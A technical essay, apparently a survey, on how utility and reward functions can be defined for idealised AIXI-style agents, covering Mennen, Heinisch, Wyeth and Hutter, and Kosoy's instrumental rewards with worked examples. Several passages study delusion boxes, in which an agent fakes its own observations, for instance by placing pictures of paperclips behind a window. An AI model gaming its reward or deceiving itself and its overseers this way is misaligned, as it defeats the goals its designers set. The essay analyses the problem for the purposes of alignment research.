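In Hutter's version for long lives, AIXI looks a finite number of steps ahead and acts as though its life ended there. A utility that depends on everything that happens should also depend on actions beyond that point, so Mennen removes the limit. Let $\pi$ be any policy that agrees with the history and takes action $a_t$ next, and let $a^{\pi q}$ be the infinite sequence of actions that results when $\pi$ interacts with $q$. The agent now chooses

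$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\; \sup_{\pi} \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{<t}) = x_{<t}} U\bigl(q, a^{\pi q}\bigr)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The symbol "sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no policy exceeds. With infinitely many policies there may be no best one, so Mennen cannot write "max".

He gives an example in which this rule fails badly. The agent can either wait or cash in. Its utility is $1 - 1/n$ if it first cashes in at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. At step 10, cashing in gives 0.9, but the supremum for waiting is 1 because the agent can still achieve utilities arbitrarily close to 1 by cashing in later. At step 1,000, cashing in gives 0.999, but the supremum for waiting is still 1. The agent therefore waits at every step and ends up with a utility of 0.

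The example violates a continuity condition. Two sequences of actions are close if they agree for a long time before they differ. The condition requires that as sequences approach a limit, their utilities approach the limit's utility. As $n$ grows, "cash in at step $n$" approaches "wait forever" and its utility approaches 1, but waiting forever has utility 0.

Mennen proves that if $U$ is bounded and continuous in this sense for every program, a best policy exists and the agent's rule follows it. He first shows that the agent's policy is the limit of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum. When the agent fixes its action after one finite sequence of observations, some complete policy with that action comes within 1/2 of the supremum. When it also fixes its action after a second sequence, some complete policy with both actions comes within 1/4, and so on. He then shows that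 the expected utilities of these policies approach that of their limit. For policies far enough along, the utility in each program is close to its value under the limit policy, except in a set of programs with tiny total weight. Because $U$ is bounded, those programs contribute little to the difference in expected utility.

Continuity restricts how much the distant future can matter. A discounted sum of bounded amounts satisfies it, while an undiscounted sum usually does not. But continuity isn't necessary for a best policy to exist. For example, a utility function that is 1 if the agent never opens a certain box and 0 otherwise is discontinuous, but leaving the box shut is clearly best.

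For utilities that violate the condition, Mennen suggests picking a policy whose expected utility is within a tiny $\varepsilon$ of the supremum and following it permanently. An agent that recalculated at every step would start postponing again. A small chance of an accident at each step can also end the delay. Suppose that chance is one in a million, and an accident ends the process with a utility of −1,000. Waiting from step $n$ to step $n+1$ gains $1/(n(n+1))$ and loses about 0.001 in expectation, so the agent stops waiting at step 32.

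### The same choices from a utility over histories

Mennen was responding to Anja Heinisch, who had given AIXI a utility function over whole histories. In 2013, she compared the two versions and proved that they have equal expressive power. A utility over histories becomes a utility over environments if every environment assigns the same value to a given history. In the other direction, one averages over the programs that produce the percepts in $h$ in response to its actions $a$:

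$$\bar U(h) = \frac{\sum_{q \to h} U(q, a)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q \to h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}.$$

This is the averaging identity with the environment program as the hidden state. The agent's choices stay the same, but the averaged function is harder to compute.

No algorithm can tell in advance which programs will produce $h$, because some run for a very long time before they output anything. One can only run all the programs in parallel and include each one once it has produced $h$. If the utilities are computable and never negative, the numerator never decreases as more programs finish, so every estimate of it is a lower bound. A function that can be approximated from below in this way is called enumerable from below, or lower semicomputable. Estimates of the average are not always lower bounds, because the denominator grows too. Suppose a 12-bit program with utility 1 finishes first, then a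 10-bit program with utility 0, then an 11-bit program with utility 1. In units of $2^{-12}$, the numerator goes from 1 to 1 to 3, while the average goes from 1 to 0.2 to 0.43. The estimates of the average converge, but one can never tell whether the current estimate is too high or too low.

Heinisch tentatively recommends utilities over environments for this reason. The advantage is modest, since no computer can carry out either agent's rule exactly. A greater drawback of the averaged function is that it incorporates the prior, so a designer must decide how probable each program is before expressing a wish about paperclips in a closed box as a utility over histories.

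Heinisch and Mennen also disagreed about what an environment is. Heinisch attaches utilities to rules that give probabilities for percepts, and considered this pretty much equivalent to attaching them to programs. Mennen replied that a program also determines its own internal state at every step, whereas a rule for percepts may not. A program that simulates a full box and one that simulates an empty box correspond to the same rule if their outputs are always the same. Heinisch's approach would then give both programs the same utility, although Mennen had introduced utilities over programs so that an agent could care about such differences.

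### The work done by "well-specified"

Heinisch also claims that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function does not choose to build a delusion box. Her proof considers an action $d$, available only at the last step, that builds such a box in a set $B$ of environments and does something else in the others. It assumes that the designers have identified $B$ and given $d$ a utility of 0 there. The agent then takes $d$ only if

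$$\sum_{q \notin B} P(q \mid h)\, U(q, d) > \sum_{q} P(q \mid h)\, U(q, a)$$

for every other action $a$. (If the two sides are equal, it may choose either.)

For example, let $d$ be worth 1 outside $B$ and every other action be worth 0.4 everywhere. If $B$ has probability 0.7, then $d$ has expected utility 0.3 and the agent declines it. If $B$ has probability 0.5, the agent takes $d$, and half the time it ends up with a delusion box. The lemma rules out building the box for its own sake, but the agent may still build one as a side effect of the action with the highest expected utility.

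The reasoning is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption. The designers would have to find every combination of action and environment that contains a delusion box, among infinitely many environments. To illustrate how easily this goes wrong, Heinisch describes designers who want an agent to save a damsel in distress. They assign high utility to histories that they picture as a rescue, but overlook that the agent is much more likely to save a princess by playing Super Mario.

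She told Mennen that moving the utility from histories to programs left the same problem, "just phrased differently". Mennen thought the problem was fairly straightforward for AIXI, which considers both a program that contains the real thing and a program that mimics its outputs while doing something else. If $U$ counts paperclips, he is right that nobody needs a list of delusion boxes. But $U$ must identify paperclips in any program at all, including programs that simulate physics in terms no designer has thought of. A function that counted paperclip-shaped patterns would also count pictures on a simulated screen, and the agent might fill screens with pictures. Like Hibbard's specifications, the proposal assumes an algorithm that is the hard part of the problem.

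Later work on AIXI has not removed this difficulty. In *AIXI with general utility functions* (2025), Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works on AIXI with Hutter, doubts that a safe but useful utility function is easy to write down. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), he dismisses the hope of finding a clean object labelled "human values" in an alien ontology. A commenter on that post objected that the AIXI model already assumes designers can give the agent any utility function they want. Wyeth agreed that there seems to be a major obstacle. He added that even AIXI with ordinary rewards could fail similarly if a hypothesis with too much prior weight kept it believing in a bizarre mechanism behind those rewards.

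### Programs that no evidence can separate

Suppose someone has solved the recognition problem, so $U$ counts paperclips correctly in every program. The agent can feed wire into a left or a right chute. One leads to a machine that bends wire into paperclips and the other to a furnace, and nothing the agent can ever observe depends on which is which. The paperclip machine is on the left in program $L$, which is 10 bits long, and on the right in program $R$, which is 12 bits long.

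The two programs have prior odds of $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-12}$, or 4 to 1. Since they always give the same outputs, the odds are still 4 to 1 after a million steps. If these are the only two programs left, the agent sends all its wire to the left and expects 0.8 paperclips per piece.

On a universal machine with a different set of instructions, $L$ might take 13 bits and $R$ 11. An agent that used this machine would have odds of 1 to 4 and would send all its wire to the right. The two agents will never agree, even though they want the same thing and have the same evidence.

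The choice of universal machine matters much less for prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so the length of the shortest program for a given task differs between them by at most the length of a translator. Where there is evidence, it eventually outweighs this fixed difference, but no evidence can distinguish $L$ from $R$. With a 100-bit translator in each direction, changing the machine could change the odds between the shortest versions of $L$ and $R$ by a factor of up to $2^{200}$.

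The choice of universal machine may therefore determine what the agent in effect values. In any experiment, the agent with odds of 4 to 1 will behave exactly like an agent that wants wire in the left chute for its own sake.

How much this matters depends on what the agent cares about. People also rely on simplicity when they form beliefs about things they cannot check. A program that applies the same physics inside a closed box as outside it is probably shorter than one that makes an exception for the inside, and the difference may be large for most universal machines one would want to use. The agent therefore has some reason to believe that paperclips continue to exist after the lid closes. A two-bit difference between left and right, however, looks like an accident of the instruction set. Kosoy avoids such cases by restricting utility to what some experiment could reveal.

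### A world that is not among the programs

So far, we have assumed that one of the programs correctly describes the world. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to formalise the failures that critics attribute to AIXI as a model of an agent inside its own world, and to prove that they occur. A more practical agent, which considers only programs it can run in a reasonable time, has the same problem with any world at least as complex as itself.

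A reader of Heinisch's post pointed out that if no program simulates the true state of the world, an agent with a utility function over programs never evaluates $U$ on the true state. It evaluates $U$ on approximations selected for predicting observations well, not for getting the utility right.

Suppose one such approximation gives each actual observation a probability of 0.99 but places the paperclip machine on the wrong side, while another gives each a probability of 0.98 and places the machine on the correct side. After 1,000 observations, the evidence favours the first by about 26,000 to 1. As a result, the agent predicts its observations better but sends nearly all its wire to the furnace.

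One could require that worlds with similar observations also have similar utilities. The same reader objected that this assumes away the hard part. $L$ and $R$ make identical predictions but differ completely on the paperclips, so the requirement rules out the utilities that Mennen's formula was meant to allow.

### When a program stops predicting

In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter return to utilities over histories. They examine programs that stop producing output but never halt, which Mennen's formula does not account for. No algorithm can remove these programs in advance, because it would have to solve the halting problem.

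Suppose that, after some history, half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that next output 1, a quarter belongs to programs that output 0, and the last quarter belongs to programs that never output anything again. The probabilities of the next observation add up to only 3/4. A function that can lose probability in this way is a semimeasure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) interprets its value $\nu(x)$, for any sequence $x$, as the probability that what the agent sees begins with $x$. The semimeasure loss at $x$ is

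$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{a} \nu(xa),$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. In the example, the loss is a quarter of $\nu(x)$.

A utility function over infinite histories assigns no value to the missing quarter. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability of its own death. They prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, death is equivalent to moving to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0, death is the best outcome, so an agent that knows its environment seeks it.

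To make the death interpretation precise, Wyeth and Hutter show that every semimeasure with total probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences, in which the sequence ends at $x$ with probability $L_\nu(x)$. The designer must then assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. As in Mennen's proof, continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but they need utility to be continuous in the whole history, including the percepts. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Their example, like Mennen's, is an agent that can always gain by waiting one more step for a reward of $1 - 1/t$.

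They know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death, and propose treating it as ignorance instead. The agent's beliefs then form a credal set, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines as a closed and convex set of probability distributions. In the example, the set contains every distribution that gives the observation 1 a probability of at least 1/2 and the observation 0 a probability of at least 1/4. The agent judges each policy by the distribution under which its expected utility is lowest. For a utility $u$ that is never negative, this worst-case value equals the Choquet integral

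$$\oint u\, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db.$$

Let $u$ be 1 if the next observation is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0, with all probabilities conditional on the present history. The utility is certain to be at least 0.2, and the agent can count on only a 1/2 probability that it is higher, so the integral is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Assigning all of the missing 1/4 probability to observation 0 gives the same value.

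| Treatment of the missing quarter | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The history ends, with utility 0 | 0.550 |
| The worse observation follows | 0.600 |
| The agent ignores it and rescales the rest | 0.733 |

For ordinary AIXI, with discounted rewards that are never negative and can be 0, death and worst-case ignorance give the same values. This is because the worst outcome after any history is a reward of 0 forever, which is equivalent to death.

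With other rewards, the two can lead to opposite choices. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. If the end is treated as death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better. If the end is treated as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step. This adds 2/3 to the value of action 2, for a total of 4/3, so the risky action is better.

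Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the policies worth 0 and 1/3 on either interpretation, so the risky action is better on both. This change reverses the choice of the agent that expects to die, but not that of the agent that assumes the worst. That favours the Choquet integral for anyone who thinks adding a constant to a utility function should make no difference. However, Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be preferable.

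The Choquet integral also has an advantage in computability. If the utility function is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative, the value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable. As the computation runs, some programs that seemed stuck turn out to produce further output. The integral has already counted their weight at the worst possible value, so the new output can only raise the estimate. Under the death interpretation, a finite history can have a higher utility than some of its continuations, so the estimate can fall when a program turns out to continue. Wyeth and Hutter note that existing methods of approximating AIXI need only a weaker form of computability, so the result does not directly improve them.

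### Whether histories are enough

Wyeth and Hutter list Mennen's and Hibbard's proposals among earlier utility functions for AIXI-like agents and claim that their work subsumes them. But Wyeth and Hutter's utility function takes a history as its argument, not a program. Heinisch's lemma partly addresses this, since one can average a utility function over programs and give their agent the resulting function of histories. That function must also be continuous, however, and it may not be even when Mennen's condition holds.

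For example, suppose the agent must bet at its first step on whether a lamp it cannot influence will ever light up. Its utility is 1 if it bets correctly and 0 if not. Within any one program, the utility depends only on the first action, so it satisfies Mennen's condition. If the agent bets on "never" and the lamp lights up at step $n$, the utility is 0, however large $n$ is. As $n$ grows, these histories approach the one in which the lamp stays dark forever, which has utility 1. The utility is therefore a discontinuous function of histories, so it falls outside the class that Wyeth and Hutter define. The best policy still exists, since the agent only has to choose the more probable of two outcomes.

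Heinisch observed that averaging can also destroy lower semicomputability, which the theorem about the Choquet integral requires. The claim to subsume earlier work is accurate for utilities that were already functions of the history. It holds only partly for Mennen's utilities, and only after someone has evaluated the programs and chosen a prior for the average.

### A prior with no missing probability

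Wyeth's post introducing the paper had no comments by mid-September 2026, but he had published a result relevant to it. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026) constructs a prior that never loses probability. The method turns every program into a proper probability distribution and leaves those that already compute one unchanged. It runs each program in stages and collects its probabilities as long as they are consistent. If the program gets stuck or its probabilities become inconsistent, a fixed rule distributes the remaining probability.

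An agent with this prior would not need utilities for finite histories or a choice between death and ignorance. Unlike the standard prior, this one is not lower semicomputable and can only be approximated by estimates that may go up or down. Wyeth considers this a small loss, because the standard prior also loses lower semicomputability once the agent updates it on observations. The standard prior predicts some infinite sequences better. The post has not been peer reviewed, and Wyeth warns of a small chance of errors.

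The construction assigns its weights to distributions over observations, so by itself it cannot distinguish a paperclip machine on the left from one on the right. Wyeth argues that it also undermines the case for treating the standard prior as the one natural choice. The choice of prior may not matter much for an agent that only predicts, since both priors do about as well as any computable predictor in the long run. But if an agent cares which chute leads to the furnace, the choice between reasonable priors can permanently determine which chute it sends the wire down.

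## Kosoy's rewards defined by possible experiments

Mennen's agent can care which chute leads to the furnace even if no evidence will ever show which one does. Kosoy prevents this by requiring that some possible experiment give information about the reward. She motivates this requirement with an example in which an agent knows almost everything about its environment and still cannot learn to do well.

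### Two hypotheses and one observation

The environment in the example has three states. The agent starts in $s_0$, which has a reward of ½. After that it is in either $s_+$, with a reward of 1, or $s_-$, with a reward of 0. The agent has two actions, $a_+$ and $a_-$. Under hypothesis $T_+$, $a_+$ always leads to $s_+$ and $a_-$ always leads to $s_-$. Hypothesis $T_-$ swaps the effects of the two actions. The agent gets the same observation at every step, whatever it does.

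The agent knows the reward of every state. It can also recover from any mistake, because one correct action leads to $s_+$ from any state. The only other thing it needs to know is which hypothesis is true, and it can never find this out.

Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that knew the truth would get ½ at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$. The actual agent expects ½ at every step, whatever it does, for a discounted total of 5. Its Bayesian regret is therefore 4.5.

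If we replace the reward with its average given the history, which is always ½, every policy is still worth 5, by the averaging identity. But an agent that knows the true hypothesis now also gets ½ at every step, so the benchmark falls to 5.

| | Original reward | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of every policy | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of the informed agent | 9.5 | 5 |
| Bayesian regret | 4.5 | 0 |

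Kosoy explains that after averaging, the informed agent knows how the environment behaves but computes its reward as if it did not. A regret of 0 would normally mean that the agent had nothing useful left to learn, but here regret is 0 because the informed agent, which serves as the benchmark, computes its reward with no more information than the agent has.

Making the agent more patient doesn't make the problem learnable. For any discount factor $\gamma$, the regret under the original reward is $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$, which is 49.5 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the regret is a fraction $\gamma/2$ of that. This fraction approaches one half as $\gamma$ approaches 1, whereas in a learnable problem it would approach 0.

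Alice in Dominica does not perceive whether her donation saved someone, so her reward is imperceptible, but she could fly to Africa and check. The reward in the example with $s_+$ and $s_-$ is unobservable, because no possible experiment gives any information about which of the two states the agent is in. Kosoy compares it to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not the monster exists.

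### States made of observations

Nothing outside the model corresponds to the difference between the labels $s_+$ and $s_-$. Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies the probabilities of the observations that would follow each possible course of action.

She builds these states one step at a time. There is only one zero-step state, because there is nothing to observe. A one-step state gives a probability for each observation after each action. An $(n+1)$-step state does the same and also specifies, for each observation that can occur, the $n$-step state that follows it. An infinite instrumental state is a sequence of such states in which each one agrees with the shorter ones on the steps they cover. It describes how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do.

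For example, suppose a box has two levers and a lamp. A one-step state of the box is a pair of numbers $(p_1, p_2)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the lamp lights if the agent pulls lever $i$. The possible pairs form a square.

Two environments can have the same one-step state and differ later. For example, one lamp might be permanently on or permanently off, with equal probability, while another turns on or off at random at every step. Both have a probability of ½ of being on at the next step. But if the first lamp is on then, it will stay on, while the second has a probability of ½ of being on at the step after.

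Kosoy proves that if two instrumental states are different, some policy makes some history more likely in one than in the other, so repeated trials could distinguish them. She also proves that a random choice between two instrumental states is itself an instrumental state, on the straight line between them. The weights in this mixture have to change after each observation. Suppose the lamp lights with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, and the agent faces either with equal probability. Once the lamp has lit, the first environment is nine times as likely as the second, so the next state should be 90% of the way from the second environment's state to the first's. Kosoy stores each later state multiplied by the probability of the observation that leads to it, so averaging the stored values gives the correct weights.

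The example with $T_+$ and $T_-$ has only one observation, so it has only one instrumental state. Both $s_+$ and $s_-$ correspond to that state, so a reward on instrumental states must give them the same value.

Each state of a model that predicts observations corresponds to an instrumental state, so a reward on instrumental states applies to all such models. This removes the problem of the reversed $r$ in Hibbard's three-variable example. An instrumental reward can express the present value of $r$ as the probability that the reading of $v$ will be 1 at the next step if the delusion box is off, which is the same in the original and reversed models. However, the designer must describe $r$ by its effects on observations, and extending a reward written for one model to all the others is harder.

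### Why the reward must be affine

Kosoy defines an instrumental reward function as a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. "Affine" means that the reward of a random mixture is the corresponding average of the rewards:

$$R\bigl(q\mu + (1-q)\nu\bigr) = q\,R(\mu) + (1-q)\,R(\nu)$$

for any two instrumental states $\mu$ and $\nu$ and any probability $q$.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, let the reward in the lever example be $p_1 p_2$, and suppose the agent can pull one lever once. The reward is 0 in state $(1,0)$, where the first lever always lights the lamp and the second never does, and also in state $(0,1)$, where the levers are swapped. If a fair coin toss decides which of these two boxes the agent gets, the expected reward is 0. But whichever lever the agent pulls, the lamp lights with probability ½, so the agent is in state $(½,½)$, where the reward is ¼.

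The agent could not determine by any experiment whether someone tossed a coin to choose between two reliable boxes or whether each lever in its box works at random. If the reward were 0 in one case and ¼ in the other, it would depend on a difference the agent could not observe. The argument assumes that the value of a lottery is its expected value. Kosoy justifies this assumption by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so the argument is open to the same kind of objection as Savage's.

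The requirement also rules out some rewards for states that the agent can tell apart. Consider boxes in which each lever either always works or never does. There are four kinds, $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and a single pull of the right lever can distinguish any two of them. But an even mixture of the first and last is the same instrumental state as an even mixture of the middle two, so an affine reward must satisfy

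$$R(0,0) + R(1,1) = R(0,1) + R(1,0).$$

A reward of 1 when both levers work and 0 otherwise violates this equation. To estimate that reward, the agent would have to know what both levers would do, but it can pull only one.

If the agent can pull both levers in turn, it can get this information. Let the reward be the probability that the lamp lights both times when the agent pulls the first lever and then the second. For a box whose levers work independently with fixed probabilities, this is $p_1 p_2$. It is 0 for the coin toss between two reliable boxes and ¼ for a box whose levers each work independently with probability ½. These two cases have different two-step states, so there is no longer a contradiction. A reward can therefore include products of a model's parameters, as long as it is affine in the instrumental state.

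With only one pull, $(1 + p_1 - p_2)/2$ is an acceptable reward. It is 1 at $(1,0)$, 0 at $(0,1)$, and ½ at $(½,½)$, exactly halfway between. The agent can estimate it by choosing a lever at random. Let $o$ be 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if not. The agent scores $½ + o$ after pulling the first lever and $½ - o$ after pulling the second. The expected score is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + p_1\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - p_2\right) = \frac{1 + p_1 - p_2}{2}.$$

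The random choice is necessary because an agent that always pulled the first lever would learn nothing about $p_2$. The scores aren't unique. Scoring $o$ after the first lever and $1-o$ after the second gives the same expected value and keeps every score between 0 and 1.

The reward must also be continuous. Two instrumental states are close if they make nearly the same predictions for a long time, so a continuous reward can depend only slightly on the distant future. The probability that a lamp will never light if the agent leaves it alone is affine, but it is discontinuous for the same reason as the bet on a lamp in the previous section. No experiment that ends can estimate this probability without bias.

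### The equivalence with experiments

Kosoy's Theorem 1 connects these rewards to experiments. An experiment consists of a policy that can stop as well as act, and a bounded score $r(h)$ for the history $h$ at which it stops. The policy must stop with probability 1 in every environment. "Pull the lever until the lamp lights" does not qualify, because in some environments the lamp never lights.

The theorem says that the expected score of any experiment is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state at its start. Conversely, for any continuous affine reward $R$ with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with policy $\pi$ and scores between −2 and 2 such that

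$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu^\pi}\bigl[r(h)\bigr] \quad\text{for every instrumental state } \mu,$$

where $\mu^\pi$ is the distribution of histories when the agent follows $\pi$ in $\mu$.

In the first direction, the expected score is affine because mixing two environments mixes the probabilities of their histories in the same proportions. Continuity is less obvious because the experiment might last longer and longer across a sequence of environments. Suppose that, for some $\varepsilon > 0$ and every $n$, there were an environment in which the experiment lasted more than $n$ steps with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. With finitely many actions and observations, the space of instrumental states is compact, so a subsequence of these environments would converge. In the limit, the experiment would run forever with probability at least $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the requirement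 that it stop. So for large $n$, the probability of lasting more than $n$ steps is small in every environment. The first $n$ steps then almost completely determine the expected score, so two environments that agree closely on those steps have nearly the same expected score.

The converse requires constructing an experiment from the reward. In a one-step experiment, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to how much the reward can vary with that action's observations. If the reward is $0.8p_1 + 0.2p_2$, the agent pulls the first lever with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and scores 1 if the lamp lights. In a longer experiment, the quantity left to estimate after the first action and observation is an affine function of the next state, so the agent can repeat the procedure.

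When the instrumental state is infinite, affine functions of the first $n$ steps can approximate the reward as closely as desired for large enough $n$, because the reward is continuous. Kosoy writes the reward as one such approximation plus an infinite series of corrections, each of which depends on finitely many steps. She chooses the approximations so that the maximum sizes of the corrections add up to less than 1. The agent picks one term of this sum at random, with larger terms more likely, and runs the finite experiment for that term. It multiplies the result by a constant to compensate for the terms it did not pick. The constant is less than 2, so the scores lie between −2 and 2.

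For example, let the reward be $\sum_{k \ge 1} 2^{-k} q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability that a lamp is on at step $k$ if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can draw a number $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, wait until step $k$, and score 1 if the lamp is on. This takes two steps on average, but it can take any number of steps.

The theorem guarantees that the experiment will end, but its expected length may be infinite. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$ in place of $2^{-k}$, the probabilities still add up to 1, but the expected length is $\frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \cdots$, which is infinite. Kosoy's regret bound excludes such cases by requiring a limit on the expected length.

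An unbiased estimate may also be far off in a single run. If $p_1 = p_2 = ½$, the reward $(1+p_1-p_2)/2$ is ½, but the experiment above gives an estimate of −½, ½ or 1½. The agent needs repeated trials to estimate the reward accurately, but the theorem does not guarantee that it can restore the state after each one.

### A box with a shutter

Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, and a black box with levers on the outside. The levers control manipulators that can bend scrap metal inside the box, where a few mice are also causing damage. Clippy hears sounds that only hint at what is happening. The box has a window with a shutter. Opening the shutter shows Clippy the present shape of the metal, but while it is open the manipulators do not respond to the levers and move chaotically, which ruins that shape.

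Clippy can try the levers and occasionally open the shutter to see how well it has done. To make paperclips and keep them, it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time. While the box is closed, Clippy's reward depends on what it would see if it opened the shutter now. An agent whose utility was the number of paperclips it saw would have to open the shutter to get any utility.

A simplified version shows how this differs from the example with $T_+$ and $T_-$. Suppose there are only two ways to work the levers. One always leaves a paperclip in the box and the other never does, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the one that does. At each step it works the levers in one of these ways or opens the shutter, and its reward is 1 if the box contains a paperclip at the end of the step. Opening the shutter shows whether the box contained a paperclip and destroys any paperclip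 inside.

If the agent never looks, it expects a reward of ½ per step, for a discounted total of 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If it works the levers once, looks, and then always works them the correct way, it expects $0.5 + 0 + 8.1 = 8.6$. An informed agent would get 10, so looking once reduces the regret from 5 to 1.4. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the regret of looking once is 1.49, whereas the agent that can choose only between $a_+$ and $a_-$ has a regret of 49.5.

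Because the reward depends on what the agent would observe, some choices of experiment bring back the delusion box. If the experiment is to open the shutter and count anything that looks like a paperclip, Clippy can do well by sticking a picture of paperclips behind the glass, unless the experiment also includes checking for pictures. With Ring and Orseau's box, the experiment could begin by setting the box to pass observations through unchanged. The agent would then gain nothing from the pictures it programmed the box to show.

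This works as long as some experiment can reveal that the paperclips are fake. If an agent installs a delusion box that it can never switch off or detect, the world with real paperclips and the world with fake ones have the same instrumental state, so no instrumental reward can differ between them. Everitt and colleagues needed the related assumption, for belief-based rewards, that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task.

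### A load that leaves no trace

*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) reached a closely related condition from work on learning models. A predictive state representation replaces hidden states with a list of predictions for "tests", which are sequences of actions and observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of the test's observations if the agent takes the test's actions. Researchers generally consider such models easier to learn than POMDPs because they involve only observable quantities.

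In a finite POMDP, each test has a list of its probabilities from each hidden state, and each action has a list of its rewards in each hidden state. Baisero and Amato prove that a linear function of the predictions can exactly reproduce the rewards if and only if every action's list is a weighted sum of the tests' lists. This is essentially the condition for an instrumental reward function to agree with the POMDP's rewards.

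In one example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It gets a reward for picking up a load at one end when it is not already carrying one, and for unloading at the other end. It can observe whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or between them, but not whether it is carrying a load. The POMDP has ten hidden states, but the loaded and unloaded states in each cell give the same predictions because the load never affects later observations. The closest linear approximation gives a reward of ½ to both states at each end, so the best policy under it is to go to one end and stay there.

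Over runs of 100 steps, that policy earned an average of 0.6 under the true reward, compared with 4.5 for the optimal policy and 1.2 for an agent that moved at random. Baisero and Amato tested 63 problems, most from a repository of classic POMDPs, and 8 had rewards that did not meet the condition. They propose adding the expected rewards to the predictions that make up the state. This correctly represents the reward of any finite POMDP, but someone has to supply the rewards, since no experiment inside the environment can reveal them.

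The agent in the corridor knows whether it is carrying a load because it remembers which end it visited last. Kosoy defines a wider class of rewards that can use such memories. A semi-instrumental reward function, $R(h, \mu)$, depends on both the history $h$ and the present instrumental state $\mu$, and must be continuous and affine in $\mu$. After each history, there is again an experiment that estimates the reward, but the experiment may depend on the history, so an agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate the reward again.

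The drawback of this extra freedom, Kosoy notes, is that for any policy, one can easily construct a semi-instrumental reward that makes it optimal under any prior. If the policy is deterministic, the reward can be 1 as long as every action so far has followed the policy, and 0 after any deviation. For example, an agent that walks in circles forever is optimal for a reward that it gets for walking in circles. We therefore can't tell whether an agent is intelligent from the fact that some semi-instrumental reward makes its behaviour optimal.

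Kosoy thinks instrumental rewards are arguably a better model of goal-directed behaviour, because they depend only on the state of the environment. That seems right, with two qualifications. A constant reward is instrumental and makes every policy optimal, so one has to exclude trivial cases. And if the environment records the agent's actions and the agent can look them up, an instrumental reward can favour walking in circles too, so the restriction matters mostly in environments that keep no such record.

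### What the agent cannot live to see

People seem to care about things that no experiment of theirs could reveal, such as what happens after they die. Someone who buys life insurance or writes a will wants their family to be provided for, but will never observe whether it is. On Kosoy's definition, this preference is not an instrumental reward function.

Many people would be dismayed to learn that the insurer was a fraud, even if the family could never discover it during their lifetime. This suggests that the person values more than something observable, such as the family's relief when the policy is signed. The restriction is easier to defend as a claim about what an agent can learn to do well. The agent with actions $a_+$ and $a_-$ can prefer $s_+$ and act on its prior, but it can't improve. On this reading, the definition identifies the preferences for which a theory of learning is possible.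 Other preferences need a different theory, so the definition is too narrow as an account of everything an agent could want.

Kosoy notes that her formalism has no direct way to represent an agent's death, because it assumes an infinite sequence of actions and observations. Her example is a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. If assassins shoot at the person, the robot's best action may be to block the bullets with its body, even though this destroys it.

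One way to add death is a special observation that the robot never receives before it dies and always receives afterwards. All deaths then lead to the same instrumental state, which has a single fixed reward $d$. Suppose the person will survive with probability 0.9 if the robot blocks the bullets and 0.2 if it does not, and a surviving robot gets a reward of 1 if the person is alive and 0 if not. Blocking the bullets kills the robot and so earns $d$, while not blocking them earns 0.2 on average. If $d$ is 0.5, the robot blocks the bullets, as it should. But its decision does not depend on the 0.9, so it would also block bullets that were certain to pass through it and kill the person. If $d$ is 0.1, it never blocks them, even when this is certain to save the person.

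A semi-instrumental reward can do better, because the reward after death can depend on the history before it. For example, the reward could be 0.9 if the robot's last observations showed it directly in the path of the bullets. This is averaged utility again, with the same drawback as in the example with $T_+$ and $T_-$. The robot makes the right choice if its estimate is right, but the benchmark for its regret uses the same estimate, so an error in the estimate would not show up in the regret.

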